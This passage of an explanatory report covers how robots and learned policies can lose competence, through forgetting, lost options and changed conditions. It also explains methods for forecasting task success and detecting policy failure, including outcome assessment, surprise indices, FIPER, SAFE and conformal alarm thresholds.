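In 2025, Fei and colleagues similarly found that success dropped almost to zero when they changed the target in the instruction, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce. The models tended to fetch the original item, and one did nearly as well on some tasks with no instruction at all. A model could therefore achieve the good results for reworded instructions in the table above by ignoring the words, since rewording doesn't change the task.

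### The options run out

A system can keep all its skills and still have no useful action left, as happened to the stuck robot in the 2021 German white paper. IFLScience's *The Curiosity Rover Got Stuck in Atacama Rock on Mars* describes a milder case. Curiosity's drill jammed in a rock nicknamed Atacama, and the team had to solve the problem from 334 million kilometres away.

A robot usually loses options by making progress, even if it is driving well. Every metre into a building uses battery charge that the robot needs for the way back, and a passage it can enter forwards may be too narrow to turn around in.

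Blocking one route reduces a system's competence less if other routes remain. When Zhang and colleagues placed an obstacle near the target mid-task, the fourteen policies lost only 1.8 to 8.3 points. A robot arm can usually reach around an obstacle on a tabletop, but there may be no way around one in a collapsed corridor.

Their camera experiment shows more clearly how earlier actions can limit later ones. They shifted the camera either before the start or halfway through. On average, the three policies they tested did better with the late shift, because the policies had already made progress towards the target. But in 84 cases, a policy succeeded both with the original camera and with the camera shifted from the start, yet failed when the shift came halfway. In these cases the policy could handle the new view, but apparently not from the position it had reached when the camera moved.

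One cause is that many policies plan several movements at once and carry them out before processing a new image. With six policies, the arm made on average between 2.0 and 7.5 outdated movements after the change. This doesn't explain every case, because the arm made no outdated movements in 13 of the 84.

### The system changes by learning

Learning usually raises a system's competence at the task being learned, but it can lower its competence at other tasks. A neural network stores all its skills in the same set of numerical weights. Training on a new task adjusts those weights to reduce errors on the new examples, and if the old examples are absent, nothing stops these changes from making the network worse at earlier tasks. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. Beyerer and his co-authors give this as a reason developers often prefer to train a system fully before deployment instead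 of letting it learn during use.

Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, measured the effect on real robot arms. They trained π0.5 on five one-armed tasks in sequence and scored each from 0 to 100, with credit for partial completion:

| Task, in training order | Model trained on this task alone | After all five, new data only | After all five, with old data mixed in |
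|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 97.5 | 0 | 95 |
| 3 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 4 | 52 | 32 | 96 |
| 5 | 85 | 85 | 95 |
| Average | 86.9 | 31.4 | 97.2 |

Training in sequence also brought gains. Just after learning each later task, the model scored on average 11.6 points higher on it than when it learned that task alone. The published averages imply that nearly all of this gain came from task 4, whose score must have risen from 52 to about 96 or more before training on task 5 lowered it to 32.

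The remedy in the last column is *experience replay*, which mixes stored demonstrations of old tasks into the training on new ones. Keeping 2% of the demonstrations prevented any average loss on earlier tasks, but keeping only 0.2% left a loss of about 9 points.

But *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) argues that large models with broad earlier training retain their skills well. Zhu and colleagues reply that such results come from simulations with closely related tasks, that the models may already have seen those tasks in their earlier training, and that the experimenters used statistics from future tasks, which a real robot wouldn't have. According to both papers, replaying even a little old data helps, but a robot in the field can do this only if someone kept the data.

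Zhu and colleagues retrained their model between tests, as a developer would before releasing an update. A system that learns continuously during a mission changes by the same mechanism, but with less supervision. In Plattform Lernende Systeme's interview, Beyerer says that when a system works alone for months or years, under water or in space, nobody can predict in which direction or how far its experience will change it.

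Retraining can erase old skills, so an operator who knew the system yesterday may misjudge it today. Wear on a machine often produces visible or audible signs, but a retrained robot looks the same and answers to the same commands. The operator also tends to watch it do its newest task, which is the one it does well. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, someone who saw only the fifth task would have seen a score of 85, the same as a model trained on that task alone, and would not have learned that the score on the second task had fallen to zero until somebody next asked for that task.

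### Which changes are hard to detect

Sudden changes are easier to notice than gradual ones, provided the robot checks for them. When a target moves, the new image differs sharply from the one taken a moment earlier. Curiosity's wheels changed little from one day to the next, so engineers could not have detected the change by comparing them with the previous day and needed a record going back years. Smaller changes also don't always cause smaller losses of competence. In the simulated household tasks of *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), moving the robot's base by three increasing amounts cut average success from 74% to 66%, 59% and 48%, but turning the camera caused no such steady decline, and some tasks suffered less at the strongest setting than at the middle one.

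A change can also be invisible in the data the robot uses. Forgetting doesn't alter the camera images, so software that only looks for unusual images will miss it. Curiosity's wheel damage is visible only when the rover points a camera at its own wheels. In the darkened room, by contrast, a light meter on the wall would have raised an alarm about a change that barely affected the policies. Changes can affect even software built to detect failures. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues explain in *SAFECAST* (2026) that thresholds set under the old conditions can become unreliable under new ones.

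How long a human must help depends on whether the loss of competence is reversible. Darkness ends at sunrise, and an operator can sometimes free a stuck robot, but a broken tread stays broken, so the robot needs a new way of driving. Retraining restores forgotten skills if the old data still exist. Some losses can be partly repaired on the spot. When Zhang and colleagues cleaned up noisy camera images before passing them to X-VLA, its success rate rose from 40.7% to 47.7%, still well below the 67% it reached without the noise.

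Competence can also rise, sometimes a great deal. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports that extra training on altered conditions raised a policy's success with a moved camera from 58.1% to 95.4%. When a colour filter wheel jammed in one of Curiosity's cameras on Mars, the team found another way to take the same panoramas. Gains and losses can also cancel out. When HiMem-WAM's camera was moved, its success rate hardly changed, but it failed in 66 cases it had solved before and solved 67 in which it had failed.

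## How can a system predict whether it will complete its task?

A system can predict whether it will complete its task by simulating the task many times and checking how often the result is good enough, and by what margin. Beyerer and his co-authors wanted a robot to keep calculating its expected success if it carried on alone, but gave no method. A group at the University of Colorado Boulder has developed one over the past decade.

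The robot needs a *world model*, software that predicts what will happen if the robot takes a given action. The model can be a hand-built simulator or a neural network trained on recorded behaviour. Suppose the rescue robot has 60 seconds to reach a stairwell. Its software simulates the trip 25 times, using the robot's usual planner to drive a virtual copy. These simulated trips, called rollouts, differ because the model includes chance events such as a slipping track. The software then compares the 25 arrival times with the 60-second limit.

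Because the rollouts use the robot's current software, they can reveal lost abilities that camera images don't show. If retraining has erased the robot's ability to climb stairs, its virtual copy should also fail on virtual stairs, provided the simulator represents stairs well enough.

### Factorized Machine Self-Confidence

The Colorado group's framework, *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence*, separates five reasons to trust or doubt a system's forecast of whether it will complete its task. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account. It defines competence as how far a system can meet standards that an evaluator sets, with no separate test of permission. Its example is a driverless doughnut truck that must cross a road network before a motorcycle gang catches it.

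| Factor | Question | What would lower it for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Did the system translate the user's wishes into the right task? | The supervisor changes the instructions, and the software may misread them |
| Model and data validity | Does the model match reality? | The model divides space and time too coarsely |
| Solver quality | Does the planning method suit this task? | The planner has time to try only a few possibilities |
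| Expected outcomes | Will the plan probably give an acceptable result? | The supervisor adds a distant stop or shortens the deadline |
| Past experience | How did this system, or similar ones, do on similar tasks? | The truck has never done the task, or did it badly |

A good outcome forecast means little if the model or the planner is poor, and a bad one is not evidence against the planner. In one test, Israelsen and colleagues interrupted the planner's calculations. The truck normally did well on the map they used, but every simulated run now ended badly and the outcome score fell to its minimum. Someone who saw only that score would have blamed the roads. Israelsen and colleagues suggest reporting the factors side by side, or reporting the worst one, so that a good score does not hide a bad one.

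To measure solver quality, the software compares the robot's planner with a more thorough one that its designers trust. On a map with 13 junctions, the trusted planner looked nine moves ahead, and planners that looked six to ten moves ahead did about as well. On a map with 45 junctions, the trusted planner looked 25 moves ahead, and the only other tested planners that matched it looked 22 and 28 moves ahead. The same planner can therefore be adequate for a small task but inadequate for a larger one. Running the trusted planner on every new task would take too long, so the group trained neural networks on 341 road maps to predict how well the trusted planner would do.

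Israelsen and colleagues work out formulas only for solver quality and expected outcomes. They later added a partial measure of model validity, based on surprise. Measures of alignment and past experience are still mostly proposals. Alignment is especially hard to measure because nobody has a good way to calculate whether a model includes everything that matters to the user.

### Scoring the outcomes

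The simplest score would be the share of rollouts that succeed, but it treats a robot that is one second late the same as one that is a minute late. Averages can also be misleading. In 10,000 simulated runs, the truck's results formed one cluster for deliveries and another for captures, and the average wasn't representative of either cluster.

*Outcome assessment* instead weighs how far the good runs beat the target against how far the bad runs miss it:

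- U, the upper partial moment, is the average margin by which runs beat the target, with failed runs counting as zero.
- L, the lower partial moment, is the average margin by which runs miss it, with successful runs counting as zero.
- score = (U − L) ÷ (U + L)

The score is +1 if every run beats the target, −1 if every run misses it, and 0 if the margins balance. Here are four invented sets of completion times with a 60-second limit:

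| Simulated times (seconds) | On time | U | L | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 50, 50, 55, 75 | 4 of 5 | 9 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 40, 50, 50, 55, 105 | 4 of 5 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 58, 58, 59, 59, 66 | 4 of 5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 59, 59, 59, 59, 59 | 5 of 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, for example, the four punctual runs are early by 20, 10, 10 and 5 seconds. These margins total 45, so U is 45 ÷ 5 = 9. The late run is 15 seconds late, so L is 15 ÷ 5 = 3, and the score is 6 ÷ 12 = 0.5.

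The first two rows have the same success rate, but the second scores lower because its one failure is much worse. The third row shows that a small risk of a slight delay can get the same score as a small risk of a long one, a weakness that Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest calculating the score for a range of targets. The robot in the last row gets a perfect score with only a second to spare.

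A perfect score is also more likely when the software runs fewer rollouts. Even with a flawless model, a task that fails a quarter of the time will succeed in 10 out of 10 rollouts about 6% of the time, and a task that fails a tenth of the time will succeed in 25 out of 25 about 7% of the time. The group's experiments used 10 and 25 rollouts, so their highest scores don't rule out a substantial risk of failure.

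The first version of the score used the planner's *reward*, a number that designers adjust until the robot behaves as they want. Few operators could say what reward counts as success. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) instead uses outcomes that operators understand, such as arrival time or remaining battery. It also adds one unit to each successful margin, so that a run exactly on the limit counts as a success. This would raise the first row's score from 0.5 to 0.53. The software then reports the score in words, with "very good confidence" above 0.5 and "very bad confidence" below −0.5.

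Researchers can evaluate such forecasts with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the result, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A robot that predicts an 80% chance of success gets 0.04 if it succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. Lower scores are better, but they measure only the forecasts, so a robot that usually fails can still get an excellent score by correctly predicting its failures.

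### Measuring surprise

To decide when a changed situation calls for a new forecast, *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* uses a quick check called the *surprise index*:

surprise index = total probability, according to the model, of all observations less likely than the actual one

An index near 1 means that the observation is ordinary, and an index near 0 means that it is very surprising, which is the opposite of what the name suggests. Suppose the model predicts how far the robot will drive in ten seconds as a normal distribution with a mean of 4 metres and a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the robot drives 3.5 metres, the index is about 0.62. If it drives only 2 metres, the index is about 0.05.

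The software calculates the index separately for each quantity the designers chose to watch and uses the lowest value as the *model quality assessment*. One strange reading is enough to lower the assessment, even if the others are normal.

The event-triggered algorithm combines this check with outcome assessment:

1. Before departure, the software simulates the task several times. It stores the predicted positions for each moment, scores the outcomes and reports the score to the operator.
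2. During the task, the robot measures its position at regular intervals.
3. The software compares each measurement with the stored prediction for that moment and calculates the surprise index.
4. If the index is above a threshold, the robot continues and the old forecast stands. If it is below, the software simulates the rest of the task from the robot's current position, replaces the stored predictions and reports a new score.
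5. The robot repeats steps 2 to 4 until the task ends.

A low index shows that the model is wrong but not why. If mud has slowed the robot and the model contains no mud, the new rollouts will start from the right place but still simulate dry ground. The new forecast improves only if the software can also correct the model. In the experiments, the robot detected obstacles with its camera, and the software added copies of them to the simulator.

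### Tests on ground robots

The 2023 experiments used a simulated and a real wheeled robot, each in an area of 4 by 10 metres. The robot could follow a planned route and stop, but it couldn't find a way around an obstacle. There were 20 runs in each condition, and the table gives the average model quality:

| Condition | Simulated robot | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rough ground that the model included | 0.88 | 0.91 |
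| Rough ground that the model lacked | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Unexpected obstacle across the route | 0.08 | 0.26 |

For the real robot, sandbags formed the rough ground and a cardboard box was the obstacle. The ground was the same in the first two conditions, so the difference between them comes from what the model contained. The check therefore measures how unexpected events are, not how difficult they are. If the model forecasts failure and the robot then fails, the check can register nothing unexpected.

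The averages of 0.88 and 0.91 in the first row suggest that the model predicted much more variation than occurred. If a model's uncertainty estimates are correct, the index for one quantity averages 0.5, and the lowest of several indices averages no more than that. Overestimating variation makes false alarms rarer but also makes the check slower to respond to real problems.

A further simulation put rough ground and then a wall in the robot's way and compared seven thresholds from 0 to 1. At 0 the software never redid its first forecast, and at 1 it redid it at almost every check. A surprise check took 0.003 seconds on average, while a full reassessment with ten rollouts took about 46 seconds. Higher thresholds gave more accurate forecasts (the correlation between threshold and error was −0.75), but the robot spent a larger share of the mission computing (a correlation of 0.86). The paper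 recommends a threshold close to zero as a compromise, though it suggests a higher one for a Mars rover than for a food delivery robot, which should not stop often.

"Accurate" here means close to a forecast that the software recalculated at every step. The experiment didn't compare forecasts with how missions ended, so an error in the simulator could have affected both forecasts equally. The 60-second limit also covered only driving time, so a robot that drove for 50 seconds and reassessed itself once would have met the limit, even though it would have needed about 96 seconds in total.

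The paper's only test with a human was a demonstration in which its first author played the supervisor. This time the limit was 100 seconds, including computing time. In each of ten runs, the robot stopped when a box appeared in front of it. Its predicted position kept moving forward while its real position didn't, so the index fell below the threshold of 0.05 and the software made a new forecast. The robot reported "very bad confidence", and the author steered it around the box with a game controller and handed back control. After another forecast, it reported "very good confidence" and finished the route alone. The demonstration shows that the parts work together on a real machine, but not that an ordinary operator would make better decisions, because this supervisor had helped design the system. The Colorado group has run separate user studies of confidence reports, mostly with forecasts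 made before the mission.

The evidence that reassessment improves results is stronger when the machine acts on it directly. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) simulated a vehicle that delivered cargo to whichever of three places it had the highest confidence in. It made 100 attempts in each condition. When craters and dust zones stayed where the map showed them, a single forecast before departure worked as well as the event-triggered method, and both beat a random choice. When the obstacles moved during the trip, the event-triggered method delivered significantly more cargo than either alternative. In a second test, confidence fell when obstacles appeared and rose when they vanished, so the method can also show when an operator could hand work back to the machine.

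The vehicle had an unusually good model, an exact copy of its simulated world except for obstacles it hadn't yet seen. It also monitored the number of craters and dust zones within sensor range, so it could reassess before it reached them. The wheeled robot monitored its own position, which deviates from the forecast only after something has slowed or stopped it.

### Tests on a simulated aircraft

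The wheeled robot followed routes from a conventional planner, and the delivery vehicle had learned by trial and error how to drive to each of its three destinations. In a 2025 study, Conlon and colleagues applied outcome assessment to a simulated fixed-wing drone that had learned how its controls affect its flight. The drone had a wingspan of 2.6 metres, and its mission was to visit as many of six targets as possible in 60 seconds.

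A neural network learned to predict the aircraft's movements by training on 40,000 simulated one-minute flights with random control inputs. During a mission, the planner used this network to compare sequences of actions, carried out the first action of the best sequence, and planned again a second later. To forecast competence, the software ran the whole mission 25 times in Gazebo, a conventional simulator, which computed the effects of the actions the planner chose using the network.

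Conlon and colleagues compared still air with a constant wind of about 7 metres per second. The numbers in the first three rows are means, with standard deviations in brackets:

| | Still air | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Battery left at the end | 52% (23) | 27% (23) |
| Time to first target | 17 s (4) | 16 s (8) |
| Targets visited | 3 (0) | 2.5 (1) |
| Confidence in keeping at least 40% battery | very good | very bad |
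| Confidence in reaching a target within 20 s | very good | very good |
| Confidence in visiting at least 3 targets | very good | fair |
| Confidence in visiting at least 4 targets | very bad | very bad |

The row on three targets is probably the most useful to an operator. Wind lowers the average by only half a target, but it makes the result unpredictable, from no targets to four, and the confidence report reflects this. The report on the first target is less helpful. In the wind, the aircraft sometimes reached it sooner than in still air and sometimes only in the last seconds of the mission. The label was "very good" in both conditions, which shows that a single label can hide a small chance of a long delay.

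The study used only simulated flights and didn't test the forecasts against separate missions. Confidence fell when wind made the mission harder, as it should, but the study doesn't show how often a "very good" forecast would come true.

Simulating the 25 missions took about 47 seconds, while scoring them took 0.0005 seconds. The simulation time is acceptable before take-off but would be a serious problem during flight, because a fixed-wing aircraft, unlike a ground robot, cannot stop while it computes. Reusing parts of earlier rollouts could save time, although a sudden change in the weather might make those rollouts useless.

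A learned model can also supply the forecast itself. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, use a neural network to predict the whole sequence of states from a starting point and a series of actions. They separate uncertainty due to the model's learning from uncertainty inherent in the task. The difference matters to an operator because more training data could reduce only the first kind. Some robot policies from 2026, such as the one in *ΔWAM*, already learn to predict how a scene will change. They could in principle provide the model for such forecasts, though a model good enough for choosing the next movement may still be poor at predicting failure a minute ahead.

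### DARPA's programme on competence

DARPA partly funded both the ground-robot and the aircraft studies. DARPA's *CAML* describes the aims of the Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme, which the agency announced in 2019 and has since completed. The programme aimed to build learning systems that could identify their abilities, the conditions in which they had learned them and the situations in which their strategies apply. Operators would use this information to choose a machine for a task and decide how much autonomy to give it.

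DARPA programme manager Jiangying Zhou gave the example of a passenger choosing between two driverless cars on a rainy night. One car reports that it distinguishes people from objects with 90% accuracy in such conditions and has done the task more than 1,000 times. The other reports 99% accuracy but has done the task fewer than 100 times. The passenger has to decide whether the second car's higher accuracy outweighs its shorter record.

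Four companies received contracts worth $20.9 million in total: SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne and BAE Systems, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence*. The programme also required its researchers to specify how they would test a competence report. Israelsen and colleagues list four criteria:

- coverage: whether the report includes everything that affects competence
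- correctness: whether it gets the effect of each influence right
- fidelity: whether it predicts the level of competence accurately
- reliability: whether the system then maintains that level

BAE Systems developed software called MindfuL with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Shephard Media's *DARPA machine-learning programme includes audit software* reports that MindfuL's first release could detect when a system entered an environment it had not been trained for. A later BAE paper, *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (2022), describes software that predicts how well a network will estimate the distance to obstacles from camera images. The researchers generated 80,000 simulated images in conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night. Their software learned which conditions affected the network's performance, then used the current conditions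 to predict it. This avoids simulating the mission again, but it needs records from similar conditions.

Military & Aerospace Electronics (2019) reported that the call for proposals had asked for demonstrations on military platforms. The studies described here used only simulators and one small laboratory robot.

### Where the forecast fails

A forecast from simulation depends on the accuracy of its model. Simple models are quick to build and run but can give wrong answers, while realistic ones take more time and resources. Even a robot that adds new obstacles to its model may not predict correctly how they will affect it. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment* gives the example of a concrete block and a cardboard box of the same size, where only the box is easy to drive over. The rescue robot would have to predict how a particular slab will tip under its tracks, and according to the 2021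 German white paper, good terrain models are rarely available for disaster areas. Simulation seems better suited to warehouses and mapped roads.

The surprise check can correct some of these errors, but only in the quantities that designers chose to monitor. If the software monitors only position, the battery can drain at twice the expected rate and leave the robot without enough charge to get back. The index stays high because the robot is still where the model predicted.

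Monitoring every quantity also works poorly because it causes too many false alarms. With an accurate model and a threshold of 0.05, one quantity triggers a false alarm in 5% of checks. Three independent quantities trigger at least one false alarm in 14% of checks, and twenty do in 64%. If every alarm starts a 46-second reassessment, the robot will hardly move. Designers can lower the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the robot then reacts only to larger deviations.

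The check also assumes that the robot's measurements are right. In the laboratory, external cameras tracked the robot's position precisely, and printed markers identified the obstacles. In a dusty stairwell, the robot has to estimate its position from its own sensors. If it calculates its position from the rotation of its wheels and they spin on loose rubble, the estimate will advance as the model predicted, and the index will stay high even though the robot isn't moving.

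## How can a system detect that its perception or learned policy is failing?

A system can detect a failing policy by monitoring the policy's inputs and outputs, without simulating the rest of the mission. It can check whether the camera images look unfamiliar, whether the policy's proposed actions disagree with one another, whether the run resembles past failures, and whether the assumptions behind the robot's design still hold. Because these checks detect only symptoms of failure, they can raise false alarms or miss real failures.

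### Unfamiliar input

An image unlike any in the policy's training data is a reason to doubt the policy's output. Detectors usually measure how different the image is in the policy's internal representation, the list of numbers its network reduces each image to, because a difference there is more likely to affect the robot's actions than a difference between pixels.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses random network distillation. The software creates a small neural network with random weights that never change, then trains a second network to reproduce the first one's outputs on data from successful runs. The second network does this well only for inputs similar to its training data, so the two outputs differ when an image is unfamiliar. The size of the difference is the novelty score.

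A high score means that an image is new, but the policy may still succeed on it. Römer and colleagues also tested an older method, which measures how far an image lies from clusters of familiar ones. It raised false alarms on 76% of successful runs. Many test runs contained altered objects or positions, and the method could barely distinguish the changes the policy could handle from those it couldn't.

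### Disagreement among proposed actions

Many robot policies are partly random, so they can propose different movements for the same image. Software can sample a batch of proposals at each moment and compare them. The policy has a clear plan if all the proposed movements go toward the handle of a cup, for example, but probably doesn't if they go in all directions.

Variance can be a misleading measure of disagreement when a task has several good solutions. Suppose a robot has to drive around a post and can steer anywhere from −1 (hard left) to +1 (hard right). Ten proposals split evenly between −1 and +1 have a variance of 1. Ten proposals spaced evenly from −0.9 to +0.9 have a variance of only 0.33, even though some of them lead straight into the post. Römer and colleagues therefore use *entropy*, which measures how many different groups the proposals fall into. With ten equal bins across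 the steering range, the first batch has an entropy of 1 bit and the second 3.3 bits, so the more scattered proposals now get the higher score.

FIPER scores how unfamiliar the images are and how scattered the proposed actions are, adds up each score over a short window, and raises an alarm only when both totals are high. In tests on three simulated tasks and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair), it caught 91% of the failures and stayed silent on 65% of the successful runs. When either score alone could trigger the alarm, it caught nearly every failure but stayed silent on only 5% of the successful runs.

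The average of these two shares is called *balanced accuracy*. Random guessing would score 0.5. FIPER reached 0.78, with results ranging from 0.66 for sorting blocks to 0.96 for pushing the chair. It needs no examples of failure, and on average its alarms came about 30% of the way through the time allowed.

The drawback is computing time, because the policy has to produce many proposals instead of one. *REAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) reports that each FIPER check took 225 milliseconds, while the policy alone took 67.

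### Reading the policy's internal state

A team that has recordings of failures can train a detector on them. *SAFE* does this for vision-language-action models. Before such a model outputs a movement, its last layer produces a long list of numbers. SAFE passes this list to a much smaller network, with one or two layers, which outputs a failure score. This adds less than a millisecond because the model has already computed the list.

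The idea came from plotting these lists for one model on ten simulated tasks. Whatever the task, the points for failed runs moved into a region that the points for successful runs stayed out of. In one run, the point entered this region when the robot dropped a pot. If failure looks similar across tasks, a detector can learn it from some tasks and recognise it in others. A general-purpose robot needs such a detector because its operators keep giving it new tasks.

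To train the SAFE detector, the researchers ran the policies many times and labelled each run as a success or a failure, without marking when the failures happened. One version of SAFE scores each moment separately and adds up the scores, while the other has a memory of earlier moments. The researchers tested both versions on tasks left out of training.

They report the results as *ROC-AUC*, which is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. On a scale of 0 to 100, guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100. The table gives results for unseen tasks:

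| Signal | Simulation, average | Real robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Token uncertainty (four versions) | 54–62 | 46–54 |
| Similarity to stored successes and failures | 74 | 60 |
| SAFE, with memory | 77 | 59 |
| SAFE, adding up scores | 78 | 64 |

Token uncertainty applies to models that build a movement from discrete units, or tokens, as a chatbot builds a sentence. The model gives each token a probability, and a low probability suggests uncertainty. Only two of the four simulated settings used such models, but SAFE's better version also averaged 77 on those two, so its lead doesn't depend on the choice of settings.

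Much of the lead comes from using the internal state in any way, because simply comparing it with stored runs already scores 74. An ROC-AUC of 78 measures how well the scores rank the runs before anyone chooses an alarm threshold, not the percentage of alarms that are correct.

The result for the real arm is much weaker. The researchers used 13 tasks, from closing a drawer to unfolding a cloth, and held three back from training each time. SAFE scored 87 on the tasks it had trained on and 64 on the others. It had apparently learned how the training tasks fail much better than what failures have in common. The researchers suspect that more varied tasks fail in more varied ways. Their plot of the real runs does not clearly separate successes from failures.

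### Setting the alarm threshold

*Conformal prediction* is a way to choose the threshold from past runs so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The team sets aside some successful runs that it didn't use to train the detector, say 19.
2. For each run, it notes the highest failure score that the run reached.
3. It sorts the 19 scores from low to high and takes the 18th as the threshold.
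4. During a mission, the software raises an alarm if the score exceeds the threshold.

If a new successful run resembles the 19 old ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 20, or 10%. For n runs and a false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

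The number of calibration runs limits how low a false-alarm rate this method can guarantee. Römer and colleagues had only ten runs for each real task, so the method can't guarantee a rate below 1 in 11 unless the team switches the alarm off.

SAFE uses a version in which the threshold changes during a run, because the scores of successful runs change too. The software calculates the average score at each moment and adds a margin wide enough to keep the desired share of successful runs below the threshold from start to finish. Setting the threshold separately for each moment is simpler but loses this guarantee, because every step then adds another chance of a false alarm. FIPER's 91% and 65% came from this simpler method. With a guaranteed threshold, it caught 72% of the failures and raised no alarm on 84% of the successful runs.

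The guarantee limits false alarms on successful runs, but not missed failures. Even a detector that produced random numbers could satisfy it. With the false-alarm rate set to 10%, that detector would raise an alarm on about 10% of successful runs and about 10% of failures. To limit missed failures in the same way, a team would need a collection of failures that resembled future ones.

Even the guarantee on false alarms depends on new runs resembling the calibration runs. *SAFE* set its thresholds on familiar tasks and applied them to unfamiliar ones, and false alarms exceeded the chosen rate in three of five settings. FIPER's guaranteed threshold also produced 16% false alarms at chosen rates of 1–10%, probably because the test runs included altered conditions. A rescue team that calibrates its robot on a training ground should expect false alarms to exceed the chosen rate in a real collapsed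 building.

### What an alarm means when failures are rare

A false-alarm rate of 10% is also easy to misread as meaning that 90% of alarms are right. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 runs and 50 of them fail. Its detector catches 80% of the failures and raises false alarms on 10% of the good runs:

| | Run fails | Run succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |

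An operator who responds to all 135 alarms will find a real failure in only 40 cases, or 30%, even though the detector's balanced accuracy is 0.85, better than FIPER's average. With FIPER's own rates, there would be about 46 correct alarms and 333 false ones, so only 12% would be correct.

The alarms are still informative. A run's risk of failure is 5% before any alarm, 30% after one, and about 1% if the detector stays silent. Whether a 30% risk justifies interrupting an operator depends on how disruptive the response is and how much damage a failure would do. It may justify asking the operator to glance at the video but not to take over completely.

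Laboratory results can hide this problem because the tests contain so many failures. *SAFE* collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each task on its real arm. If half of the 1,000 runs failed, the same detector would give 400 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so 89% of its alarms would be right. The share of correct alarms also shrinks as policies improve. If only 10 runs in 1,000 failed, the same detector would give 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones.

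### Detectors under changed conditions

In August 2026, Rajaprakash and colleagues tested SAFECAST, a method for making failure detectors more reliable when conditions change. They altered some of the conditions, for example by putting distracting objects on the table or rewording the instruction, and reran the unchanged policy. They used these runs to train a SAFE-style detector and to set its threshold.

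They measured the results partly with *F1*, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of failures caught. A perfect detector scores 1, and the one in the example of 1,000 runs scores 0.43. The table compares the two methods with a rule that predicts failure every time:

| Policy | Always predict failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
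| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in every row, but for π0 on the real robot, both scored lower than the rule of predicting failure every time. This is partly because that rule gets a high F1 score when failures are common. Its score of 0.73 implies that about 58% of those runs failed. In the example with 50 failures in 1,000 runs, it would score only 0.10.

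The detectors were still weak in that setting. The table averages scores over alarm settings from cautious to very sensitive, and even at the most sensitive one, SAFE reached only 0.59 and SAFECAST 0.67. The small amount of data may be one reason, since the original training set for the real π0 had 44 runs. Training on simulated runs and choosing the threshold on altered real ones gave a better F1 (0.52) than using only real data (0.48).

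Rajaprakash and colleagues also report ROC-AUC, but their figures aren't comparable with those in *SAFE*. They calculated the area from the alarms produced at a series of conformal thresholds, which don't cover the whole curve. As a result, a rule that always predicts failure scores 0 on their measure instead of the usual 0.5. In their tests, SAFECAST raised the score from 0.26 to 0.38 for π0 on the real robot and from 0.55 to 0.67 for π0-FAST.

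The detectors generally did worse when the altered runs also included changes in lighting and texture and further kinds of rewording than when they included only distracting objects and simple paraphrases. The method also doesn't restore the conformal guarantee, and it may still fail under changes that nobody thought to include. For example, a team preparing a rescue robot could stage dust and darkness in advance, but not every way a building can collapse.

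### Finding the failure sooner

SAFE's training data has only one label per run, so the detector learns to give high scores to every moment of a failed run, including those when the robot was doing well. If an arm picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, the good grasp counts as part of the failure. Later work tries to fix this weakness.

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, train their detector with two different demands. The highest score in a failed run must exceed the highest score in a successful one. And within a failed run, the average score after the steepest rise must be higher than the average before it. The detector can then find the bad moment without anyone marking it. Here are the balanced accuracies on unseen tasks:

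| Policy and setting | SAFE, adding up scores | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| π0, simulated | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| π0.5, simulated | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| π0.5, real arm, cubes | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| π0.5, real arm, kitchen | 0.88 | 0.97 |

The real-robot results are far better than SAFE's original ones, though the two experiments used different robots, tasks and measures. In the third row, simple similarity to stored runs scored 0.70, almost as high as the new method. Park and colleagues also used a general vision-language model to judge from the video so far whether the robot was failing. This was less accurate (0.71 against 0.84) and took 2.3 seconds per step instead of a thousandth of a second.

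All these detectors use what has happened so far or what the policy is computing now, whereas Liu and colleagues' ReAP tries to evaluate an action before the robot carries it out. One network first learns to recognise failure in camera images. A second network then takes the current image and the proposed movements and predicts the internal representation of the image that would follow, which the first network scores. The system raises an alarm if either the current image or the prediction indicates failure.

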